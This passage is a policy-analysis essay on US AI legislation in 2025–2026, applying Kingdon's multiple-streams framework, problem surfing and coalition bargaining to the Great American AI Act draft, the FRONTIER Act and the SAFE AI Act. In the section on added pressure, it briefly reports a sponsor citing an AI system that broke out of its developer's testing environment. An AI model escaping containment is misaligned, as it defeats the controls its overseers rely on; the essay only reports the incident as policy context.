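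That pattern has held up fairly well. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *The garbage can model of organizational choice*, rebuilt the model and concluded that some of the original results might be artefacts of how the program worked, but that the basic insights held under a wide range of conditions. Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, had human subjects act as the decision makers. Most used a strategy consistent with the model's, but others' behaviour varied more, which helped the group coordinate but hindered learning that could have improved its performance.

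### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon adapted the garbage can model to the US government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). His multiple streams framework treats problems, proposals and politics as three streams that develop largely separately, with different people working in each at different speeds. A large change becomes likely only when somebody joins the three.

The problem stream contains the conditions that people want officials to take seriously. Officials hear about these conditions through indicators (such as a rising count of AI incidents), feedback from existing programmes, and focusing events, which are sudden events that draw attention to a danger. AISI's July 2026 trials produced a small focusing event and some feedback, since AISI learned that its own network controls were too loose.

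The policy stream contains proposals that civil servants, academics, consultants and interest-group staff develop, mostly out of public view. Kingdon compared the early ideas to a "primeval soup", in which most disappear and a few combine. Over months or years, the specialists discuss, amend and recombine the remaining ideas until other people are used to them, a process he called softening up.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, list four criteria a proposal must meet to survive among specialists. The specialists must believe it would work technically, find it compatible with their values, and expect the public to tolerate it, and the money must be available. Incident reporting for AI probably does well on all four. Licensing does less well on values, at least among people who share R Street's objections to it. A limit on computing power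 also raises a technical doubt, because officials would need a way to detect who was breaking it.

The political stream consists of the national mood, campaigns by interest groups, and changes of government or leadership. A proposal that specialists have liked for years can stall while the governing party dislikes it, then move quickly after an election, even though neither the proposal nor the problem has changed.

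A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the streams, a step Kingdon called coupling. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law is due to expire, and others open because of an accident or scandal. Windows for AI policy opened in 2023 and 2026. Policy entrepreneurs usually cannot open a window themselves, and softening up takes much longer than most windows last. Windows therefore mainly benefit proposals that specialists had already finished, even if another remedy would have suited the new problem better.

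### Starting from the problem or from the solution

Nikolaos Zahariadis, a political scientist who built on Kingdon's framework, distinguished two kinds of coupling. In consequential coupling, officials already regard something as a problem, and a policy entrepreneur attaches a worked-out proposal to it. In doctrinal coupling, the entrepreneur starts with a favoured proposal and uses a political opening, such as a change of government, to get it onto the agenda. The problem it is paired with serves mainly to justify the proposal and may not seem especially pressing to anyone.

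Independent testing of AI models could reach the agenda through a crisis or through a new president's priorities. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a chain of hospitals. Officials want to prevent a second attack, and a group that has favoured testing for years offers them a bill. The officials can judge the bill by asking whether its tests would have found the ability the criminal used. Now suppose instead that a new president has promised to make American AI dominant, and the same group offers a bill, perhaps with identical wording, as a way to reassure foreign customers. The president's staff will judge it by sales, and they may be content with tests that impress customers but have little to do with attacks on hospitals.

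The Trump administration's reuse of the AI Safety Institute as CAISI resembles the second route, doctrinal coupling. This kind of coupling can help people worried about catastrophe by preserving a programme under a government that does not share their worry, but the new purpose may gradually change what the programme does.

### Problem surfing

Some advocates attach the same proposal to one prominent problem after another. Researchers call this problem surfing, after Kingdon's comparison of advocates to surfers waiting for a wave. An energy company, for example, has an interest in presenting its product as the answer to pollution in one decade and to dependence on foreign fuel in the next. Even when a problem is prominent, an advocate needs a favourable political situation and a proposal that specialists accept in order to succeed.

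Jessica Boscarino studied this practice in American forestry policy in *Surfing for Problems* (2009). Building on Kingdon's metaphor, she described advocates who continually search for the next big problem to which they can attach the policies they want. Her account is compatible with the finding by Berry and colleagues that lobbyists hardly ever reframe an issue, because they asked whether the arguments on an existing issue had changed. The advocates Boscarino described don't have to persuade anyone to see an old dispute differently. They can take their proposals to a new dispute, where the opponents and the congressional staff may be different people.

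Kingdon and Boscarino both assumed that surfing could at worst fail, leaving the advocate no worse off than before. *Wipeout?*, by Fitch-Roy, Benson and Mitchell, describes a European Union case in which advocates surfed successfully and damaged another of their own causes.

In 2007 European leaders set three targets for 2020: to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20%, get 20% of energy from renewable sources and improve energy efficiency by 20%. The renewable target was binding on each country. When the EU was setting targets for 2030, most business lobbyists wanted a single emissions target that would leave the choice of technology to the market. Environmental groups and the renewable and efficiency industries wanted separate targets again. They had been influential in 2007, but this time they were surprisingly quiet.

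Fitch-Roy and colleagues looked for the reason in documents and in 32 interviews with lobbyists and officials, and found much of it in a different campaign. Companies had too many permits in the EU's emissions trading system, a market in permits to pollute, and the price had fallen below €10 per tonne, too low to affect most investment. In response, a small environmental group called Change Partnership assembled the Friends of ETS, a coalition of more than 40 organisations that included wind companies and makers of energy-saving equipment alongside oil companies, utilities and think tanks.

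The coalition described the failing market as the main crisis in European climate policy and brought it up at every opportunity. When the European Commission announced something about energy efficiency, the coalition talked about the crisis in emissions trading. It even argued that the EU's efficiency law would make the crisis worse, because lower energy use would leave even more permits unused. The campaign did well by its own standards. The EU held back some permits from auction and later agreed to a permanent reserve to stabilise the market.

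But the members had committed themselves to arguing that separate targets were part of the problem. "We simply couldn't talk about multiple targets," one interviewee recalled. Wind companies and environmental groups could not easily argue that efficiency rules undermined the carbon market while also asking for more of them. In October 2014 European leaders chose a 40% cut in emissions and a 27% share for renewables, binding on the EU as a whole but not on individual countries. The Commission's modelling had projected a share of 24% to 27% without a renewables target.

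Other causes contributed. The main renewable energy federation was collapsing after a dispute over a building and went into liquidation in spring 2014. The economic crisis had made governments anxious about costs, the Commission was divided, and Germany, previously the strongest supporter of separate targets, was occupied with an election. Fitch-Roy and colleagues offer their account as a complement to these explanations. Nobody can say how much the renewables lobby would have won without the coalition. Surfing also worked in the same negotiation for supporters of energy efficiency, who linked their cause to fears about gas supplies after the events in Ukraine in 2014.

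Fitch-Roy and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of backfire. Two policy windows on closely related issues must be open at once. The advocates must organise for one in a way that limits what they can ask for in the other, typically by joining a coalition with very different members. And their argument in the first window must take a side in the main dispute in the second.

All three could happen in AI policy, particularly when Congress bargains over child safety and the preemption of state AI laws at the same time. Suppose a safety group joins a coalition whose agreed message is that companion chatbots are the real danger from AI and that speculation about superhuman machines is a distraction. The coalition might win its chatbot law, but if a frontier-model bill comes up in the same session, the group will have to contradict either itself or its partners.

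### What a broader problem does to a proposal

Changing the stated problem also changes which proposals compete. Invented scores can illustrate this. Each proposal gets one score from 0 to 1 for readiness, meaning how far specialists have worked it out, and another for how well it fits the stated problem. Its weight is the product of the two scores, and its share is its weight divided by the total weight of all the proposals.

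Suppose an advocate wants independent testing of AI models. The advocate first defines the problem narrowly as "powerful models may have dangerous abilities that nobody has checked", and only two proposals are closely relevant. The advocate then broadens the problem to "AI is harming people", and three more proposals become relevant.

| Proposal | Readiness | Fit | Weight | Share, narrow problem | Share, broad problem |
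|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 67% | 20% |
| Incident reporting | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 33% | 10% |
| Age checks for chatbots | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | not relevant | 36% |
| Labels on AI-made images | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | not relevant | 18% |
| Retraining for workers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | not relevant | 16% |

Testing's share falls from two thirds to one fifth even though its scores have not changed. In practice its fit would probably fall too, because laboratory tests would miss most of the harms people now have in mind. If its fit drops from 0.8 to 0.4, its share drops to 11%.

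Broadening the definition can still be worthwhile, because more people may want the government to do something. If a legislature picks exactly one proposal, the share can be read as the chance that it picks testing. If the chance of any action was 10% under the narrow definition, testing had a chance of about 7%. If the broad definition raises the chance of action to 40%, testing has a chance of 8% when its fit is unchanged, but only about 4% when its fit has halved. The advocate gains only if the chance of action grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. In this example, the break-even factor is a little over three if the fit is unchanged and six if it has halved.

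Legislatures often combine proposals, so the rivalry is not always this strict, and nobody can measure readiness or fit precisely. Still, the example suggests that advocates who disagree about tactics differ on two estimates: how much a broad problem raises the chance of any action, and how many better-prepared rivals it lets in. Advocates can also improve their position by preparing. If they finish drafting the testing bill and raise its readiness from 0.5 to 1, its share under the broad definition rises from 20% to 33%, provided its fit stays the same.

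### Which problems reached US AI policy

Proposals were accumulating in the policy stream for AI well before most people had heard of the subject. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) used Kingdon's framework to study 63 documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 and listed as key documents on AI. The documents totaled about 2,300 pages and included strategies, scientific reports, budgets and ethical principles. Schiff recorded which problems, solutions and frames appeared in each paragraph.

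Ethics appeared as a frame in almost all the documents (57), compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for geopolitics. But Schiff found that innovation was the most used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. Agencies tended to discuss ethics in introductions and mission statements, and to say less about it in their specific solutions.

The events that agencies mentioned were even more lopsided. Nearly 96% of the focusing events were of the kinds Schiff called traditional: technical advances, geopolitical and military developments, AI adoption by companies and government, AI victories at games, and warnings from experts. Only ten documents mentioned any protest, scandal or disaster, although newspapers had reported wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Because expert warnings count as traditional, the 96% does not directly measure how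 far officials ignored catastrophic risk, but Schiff notes separately that warnings like those of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear.

The most common problem in the documents was that the country might fail to realise the benefits of AI. Cohen and colleagues described the computer similarly in 1972, as a product for which people were seeking uses. The four most common solutions, which made up 53% of the total, were cooperation between government and industry, research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training. Even ethical concerns were often about realising the benefits of AI. For instance, agencies wanted the public to trust AI so that people would be more willing to use it.

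Schiff suggests three reasons why talk of ethics so seldom led to ethical measures. The first two, acceptability and feasibility, are among Kingdon's criteria for whether a proposal survives. Officials could accept a technical fix for privacy or bias, but strict precautionary regulation probably went beyond what American policymakers would tolerate. On feasibility, the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that people agreed that ethics should affect AI standards, but that nobody was sure how, or whether the science was good enough. The third reason is venue, since each agency interpreted broad ethical aims in terms of its usual work. The road safety agency, for example, could deal with crashes but hardly with inequality.

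These explanations are plausible, but the study cannot confirm them. Finished documents show what officials were willing to publish, and to test the explanations a researcher would also need the proposals that specialists considered and dropped. Schiff did all the coding alone, so we don't know whether another reader would have classified the paragraphs the same way. The documents come mostly from the executive branch, leaving out congressional hearings and private lobbying, and the last of them appeared almost two years before ChatGPT.

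For catastrophic-risk measures, the most useful finding may be about a middle group of solutions that Schiff called hybrid. These include risk assessments, technical standards, and monitoring and reporting, which agencies could justify either as protection for the public or as ordinary good engineering. Agencies could justify independent testing and incident reporting in the same two ways. Schiff thinks such tools could serve wider social aims if people designed them to, and the designers would have to decide which risks an assessor looks for.

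### Whether anyone can test the framework

Almost any law looks like a successful coupling after it has passed. A researcher can usually find that someone had complained about the problem, that a proposal already existed and that some politician was looking for a cause. If the law fails, the researcher can conclude that the window was too narrow or the entrepreneur too clumsy. Because the theory can explain either outcome afterward, it gives little help in predicting which one will occur.

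In a 2016 review of 311 articles from 2000 to 2013 that applied Kingdon's ideas, Michael Jones and colleagues found that researchers "do not all share the same definition of concepts" (quoted by DeLeo and colleagues). If one researcher counts any news story as a focusing event and another counts only disasters, two studies that both confirm the theory may have confirmed different things. Cairney and Jones made related criticisms in another article that year.

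Other critics doubt that the streams are as separate as Kingdon claimed, and the European case gives them some support. Emissions trading was an existing policy, and its poor performance was the problem that the coalition promoted, so it belonged to both the policy stream and the problem stream. By choosing that problem, the coalition also narrowed the proposals it could defend.

DeLeo and colleagues belong to an international group of scholars who have responded by writing shared hypotheses that evidence could contradict. One is that a proposal is much less likely to reach the agenda if it fails the specialists' criteria. Another is that a problem becomes easier to promote the more an indicator worsens, the more harm a focusing event does, or the more plainly an existing programme has failed. A third is that entirely new ideas have a better chance where the specialists on a subject are less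 closely connected.

To test the first of these hypotheses on AI, a researcher could list the bills on offer in January of some year, including obscure ones, and have several people score each on feasibility, values, public tolerance and cost. The researcher would then track which bills reached the agenda. If low-scoring bills got there as often as the rest, the hypothesis would be wrong. The scoring has to be done before the outcomes are known, because almost everyone finds a successful bill feasible in hindsight.

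This reply answers the complaint that the framework is untestable, but it does not show that the framework passes the tests. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later summaries of the theory, of which 334 were described in their abstracts as applying it. These counts are evidence only of the framework's popularity. About two thirds of the 334 dealt with health, governance or the environment, and technology was one of many subjects that together made up another 19%. Schiff's study helps describe AI policy in Kingdon's terms but was not a test of this kind.

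### Decisions before a workable proposal exists

Kingdon assumed that officials have too much information and too many proposals, but Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that officials are sometimes short of both. Hemesath and Wenzelburger distinguish interpretative ambiguity, in which people read plentiful evidence in different ways, from epistemic ambiguity, in which hardly any evidence exists and nobody is sure what to measure. Their example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows the cause, which districts are in danger or whether the water will go down again. Later, measurements are available, and residents argue about sea walls and building bans.

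In the first phase, specialists cannot judge whether a proposal is feasible, so softening up barely starts. If a frightening event still creates pressure to act, officials turn to what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call ad-hoc solutions. They may apply the precautionary principle and restrict something until there is evidence that it is safe. They may also choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, borrow a policy from another field, or make a symbolic gesture. Governments applied the precautionary principle to nanotechnology and to genetically modified organisms, on which the European Community imposed a moratorium.

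Emotional appeals and the speaker's reputation count for more when there are few facts to check claims against. As knowledge accumulates, the sides become entrenched, and sweeping measures increasingly give way to smaller adjustments.

The original framework and the extension lead to different expectations about how officials would respond to a serious incident involving an AI model that nobody understands well. On Kingdon's account, they would probably adopt something specialists have already worked out, such as incident reporting or a testing programme. Under Hemesath and Wenzelburger's version, a temporary halt is more likely, because an official can order one without knowing how the model works or what a good test would look like. A purely symbolic measure is also more likely under their version.

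Hemesath and Wenzelburger's paper doesn't discuss AI, and they acknowledge that their proposals still need empirical tests. Their extension makes the framework harder to refute. They would amend the first of the shared hypotheses so that a proposal needs to meet the criteria "unless the proposal provides an ad-hoc solution under epistemic ambiguity". A defender could invoke that exception whenever a half-finished measure succeeded. To prevent this, researchers would have to establish how much people knew first, and only then look at the outcome. Hemesath and Wenzelburger suggest measuring epistemic ambiguity by expert disagreement, missing data, mentions of uncertainty in the press and the newness of the phenomenon.

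### Drafting before the crisis

People who want stronger AI rules have concluded from Kingdon's work that they should finish their proposals before the window opens. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm that cites the framework, supports this advice with three American laws. The Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue of 2008, grew largely from a three-page plan that the Treasury had drafted months before the crash. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a national commission had published nine months before the discovery of the major 2020 SolarWinds hack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

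Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give similar advice to governments in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British think tank Chatham House. They believe that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules close to impossible for now. A crisis could change that. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks. In their reading of such cases, crises tend to bring existing mechanisms into use and seldom produce new ones.

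Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend off-the-shelf treaties, divided into parts that governments could adopt quickly, with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks. They also want testing institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, with the conditions for using them settled in advance, so that officials don't have to devise a shutdown procedure during the crisis. They do not expect a crisis to produce good rules by itself, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

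The three American examples are all successes, a weakness that gabsherm partly acknowledges by calling the advice a hypothesis to test. To know how much preparation helps, one would also need to look at drafts that were ready when a crisis came but that nobody used. The PATRIOT Act is also an uncomfortable model because officials had wanted its surveillance powers before the attacks, and the attacks gave them a problem to attach those powers to. Everyone with a proposal about AI will have the same opportunity, including the companies. By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI.

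In all three cases, as gabsherm also points out, the proposals came through relationships inside the government. The Treasury did not have to persuade anyone to read its own three-page proposal. An outside group has to get even an excellent draft to the right person in the few days when that person is looking for one, and a congressional aide in a crisis is most likely to call people she already trusts. gabsherm therefore advises advocates to spend years getting to know committee staff, and to circulate proposals short enough to start a negotiation from.

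## What allies won by a broader frame add and block

An advocate who has no support among the committee staff can try to make up for it by recruiting more allies. A broader frame helps because it gives more groups a reason to care about the outcome. But the new allies have their own plans and may refuse terms the advocate would gladly have accepted.

### Expansion of conflict

Schattschneider expected the losing side of a dispute to draw in bystanders, which political scientists call expanding the conflict. He compared it to a street fight that attracts a crowd. The crowd is unlikely to split evenly between the two sides, and once it joins in, the people who started the fight may lose control of it.

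If a safety group stops warning about untested models and starts arguing that technology companies are harming families and workers, parents' groups and unions have a reason to join. The parents may want age checks and reject any bill that overrides their state's law on chatbots. A union may want a say over workplace software and reject anything that weakens state labour law. Neither has much reason to care whether anyone audits a developer's plans for preventing a catastrophe.

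Sponsors can often add an ally's remedy to a bill, though this takes money or loses votes elsewhere. Allies' objections are harder to accommodate, because each one can rule out bills that everyone else would accept. If five allies would each accept 80% of the possible bills, and their objections are unrelated, only about a third of the bills suit all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The share is larger if the allies object to the same things.

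### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

Some ideas attract allies because they are vague. In *Ideas as Coalition Magnets* (2016), Daniel Béland and Robert Henry Cox describe how policy entrepreneurs can use ideas with broad appeal to unite groups with different or even opposed aims. One of their examples is "sustainability", which both a manufacturer and an environmental campaigner can support. "AI safety" could work similarly. To a parent it may mean chatbots that don't encourage self-harm, and to a researcher it may mean keeping control of a system smarter than its makers. The two can campaign together for a long time before a draft bill shows whether they want the same policies.

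Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a related proposal for AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure without agreeing on why. For example, two people can vote to protect an endangered species even if one thinks animals have rights and the other wants to study the species for medicines. Stix and Maas thought people concerned about AI's present harms and people concerned about its long-term dangers could cooperate in this way, instead of arguing over which concern mattered more.

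This kind of agreement is more useful to a legislator than a magnet because the parties agree on a definite measure. Incident reporting is a plausible candidate. But the parties also have to agree on what to give up in exchange, and how much they will give up depends partly on why they want the measure. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years might give up many state laws for federal audits, while someone mainly concerned about discrimination in hiring probably would not.

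### Three groups and a hundred senators

A coalition can be large enough to stop a bill but unable to pass one. Suppose a bill needs 60 of 100 senators, and an AI safety group, a child-safety group and a union federation can each sway a different 14, or 42 in total. The other 58 would accept any one group's remedy, but only if the bill also overrides state AI laws.

| Bill | Safety group | Child-safety group | Unions |
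|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI developers; state AI laws overridden | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Chatbot rules for minors; state AI laws overridden | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Workplace rules; state AI laws overridden | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| All three remedies; state AI laws kept | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Together the groups have 42 senators, one more than they need to block a bill. They all support the fourth bill, but it gets only their 42 votes, so nothing passes while they stay together. If the safety group breaks away, the first bill passes by 72 to 28. The safety group gets its audits, and its former allies lose their state laws and get nothing in return. The child-safety group could do the same to the safety group by supporting the second bill.

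One solution is to narrow what the bill overrides. If a bill on audits replaced only state laws on audits, the child-safety group and the unions would lose nothing and could stay neutral. But too few of the 58 might settle for that.

### The Great American AI Act

Members of Congress tried a bargain of this sort in June 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported a 2025 attempt to block most state AI laws and put essentially nothing in their place. As Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something*, Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, persuaded by Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities.

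On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations" to judge whether the precautions were good enough. CAISI's authorised budget would be $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million.

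In exchange, federal law would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. But Roll Call pointed out in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States would keep their laws on how people use AI, along with general laws such as those on civil rights, labour and privacy.

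Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI risk, explained why the federal duties would be worth more than the state duties they copied. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department could write rules on conflicts of interest, take away a bad auditor's licence, and set a minimum standard for safety plans. Elon Musk's company xAI had satisfied California's law with a plan that Bullock called barebones.

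Even so, Bullock opposed the draft as written. No existing preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how broadly judges would read it. Bullock thought most safety advocates, and some other opponents such as child-safety campaigners, would probably support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only state frontier laws.

### Who rejected it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group with ties to Public First Action's network, began running ads in Massachusetts against preemption days before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on AI rules into a ceiling. He argued that states had acted against technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

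Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but also told Roll Call that states had already done far more for Americans on child safety and consumer protection. Neither was the main subject of the draft's safety rules, so a group concerned with advanced AI was judging a catastrophic-risk measure partly by what it did for other causes.

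Some other opponents saw no gain. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft gave up child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Trahan's office disputed that those laws were at risk. The words "nothing in return" are more telling, because they imply that the audits and incident reports have no value.

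The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposed the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). On the day of publication, the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in its *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". It added that many of the organisations it had consulted agreed.

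The draft also faced trouble among Republicans. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, supported preemption but planned to get an AI bill from Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than from Obernolte. The safety groups' support might therefore have made little difference to the draft's chances.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. They dropped the parts of the draft on subjects such as workers and schools and rewrote the preemption clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a clause that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their general laws and their rules on the use of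 AI. This is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock recommended.

The federal duties depended on a developer's size. Large developers, defined partly by spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would need an annual audit of whether they complied with their own safety plans. Very large developers, with spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a verifier to assess whether the plans were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on new evidence. Developers that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

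These changes won over some of the June opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected that the draft's preemption clause reached too far, but it backed the new bill. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, attributes this support to the narrower clause. In another of the office's releases, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Trahan's office naturally chose favourable comments, and none came from a union.

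ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that state laws would lapse at once, even though the market for private verifiers would take years to build. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the new version's had no end date. ARI also disliked letting developers make the first decision about whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks. The new version also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the new federal office.

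The July bill was better for the allies than for the safety groups in at least one respect. Child-safety and consumer groups would keep their state laws, while safety groups would get stronger federal powers but permanently lose the option of passing stricter state audit laws if the federal system worked badly. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and was still there in September.

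### Whether the alliance cost safety advocates a deal

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht blames the June rejection on choices that safety groups made a year earlier. To defeat the 2025 moratorium on state laws, they joined an alliance that ranged from Democratic activists to right-wing populists. Leicht considers this alliance very good at stopping bills but badly suited to negotiating one. Most of its members, including child-safety groups and unions, would never accept preemption in exchange for a narrow frontier safety law, so a safety group that wanted that deal would have to break with them.

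Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who liked the June draft, concedes that it would probably never have passed. He worries more about what other politicians learned from its failure. By his account, ARI's advertisements against Trahan hardly mentioned the safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. A legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or jobs now has a reason to keep quiet.

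Leicht also thinks that relying on one alliance makes safety advocates easy to attack. Public First and a rival industry-backed group both spent heavily on a Democratic primary in New York in 2026, and the safety candidate, Alex Bores, lost. Leicht would prefer a range of separate organisations, including some that could talk to security-minded Republicans or to moderates who like the technology industry. These organisations would disagree about most of AI policy, but each could make a case for frontier safety. Safety advocates would probably fight among themselves more, which Leicht considers an acceptable tradeoff.

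The opposing case starts from a political judgment that Leicht himself takes seriously, which is that Democrats are the likelier party to regulate technology companies and can hardly build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A safety group that abandons those allies for one bill may have no allies for the next. The industry has also long wanted preemption from Congress, so advocates who concede it early have little left to trade if the audits turn out to be weak.

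Leicht also says the safety groups believe their position will improve with time, because public concern about AI is growing and state laws keep getting stronger. In its own statements, ARI mostly objects to the terms, but the record since 2025 partly supports that belief. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported in December 2025 that preemption had failed for the second time that year. Each later offer required safety advocates to give up less, or gave them more.

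| Date | Proposal | Federal duties on catastrophic risk | State laws overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws | Essentially none | Most AI-specific laws |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, draft | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
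| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act, outline | Safety plans, incident reports, emergency orders | States may adopt stronger protections |

State laws helped the safety groups more than Leicht had once expected. In an earlier post, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, he had advised against joining the wave of state legislation and against seeking quick wins through alliances with groups worried about jobs or data centers. He doubted that state laws would affect what leading developers did, and he thought they would tie safety advocates to other people's unpopular ideas. Yet Bullock found that parts of the June draft came almost word for word from California's law. Without the state laws, Trahan and Obernolte would have had less to copy, and the industry would have had less reason to want a federal bargain.

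The July revision also counts against Leicht's claim that the allies could not accept a narrow trade. Public Knowledge changed its mind after the sponsors removed the terms that threatened its own concerns. This corresponds to the option of narrowing preemption in the three-group example. Leicht might reply that Public Knowledge is only one consumer group, and that the unions and the larger child-safety organisations are harder cases. He too thought the July bill "worth going for".

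It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from blocking, because the sponsors had published the June text as a draft to collect objections. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, California Democrat Scott Peters said he had supported the first version so that a better one could follow. Public Knowledge had opposed the draft while offering to help fix it, so its case is consistent with both pressure and cooperation as explanations for the improvement.

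Events also added to the pressure for legislation. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock took this as proof that the government needed proper legal powers. The week the bill was introduced, Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

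### What changed in November

Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. The June dispute was over the meaning of two words, so the summary alone can't show how much state law the new version would displace.

The clearer change came that day from three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, who released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, quotes her describing the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy welcomed the room it left for Utah to set its own safeguards.

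That answers Carson's June complaint almost exactly. It also shows that at least one Republican would sponsor federal frontier rules without insisting that they preempt stronger state laws. In the example with a hundred senators, one of the 58 now asks for less in return for support, but nobody has yet shown that enough of the others would do the same.

The outline is a poor test of the two readings because it came sixteen days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The alliance's resistance may have produced the better terms, but so may the expectation of a Democratic Congress, or the incidents and warnings of the summer and autumn. A fair comparison would need the same election and incidents, but with safety groups that had accepted the June bargain. If Republicans had kept both houses, the groups might have held out and received a worse offer.

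The better terms have also not yet become law. Bullock thinks the federal government may have to handle very dangerous AI within ten years, and possibly within two, and that it cannot build the necessary expertise in months. If that is right, waiting a year means losing time CAISI could have used to hire staff and learn to supervise auditors. The groups Leicht criticises have the stronger argument so far about the terms of the bills, but it is still unclear whether their alliance can pass one. Passage would remain difficult under a Democratic Congress, because a bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

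### Child safety as payment for preemption

Safety groups were not the only members of the alliance with an offer to consider. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, drawing on Axios. In return, Congress would pass three measures:

- the Kids Online Safety Act, which is meant to make online platforms protect minors from harm;
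- the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness;
- a federal requirement for age verification.

Free speech groups objected to the package. Senator Blackburn was leading work on its text. Public First Action's first advertisement had supported her Kids Online Safety Act, and four months later the White House was offering that bill in exchange for the removal of state AI laws.

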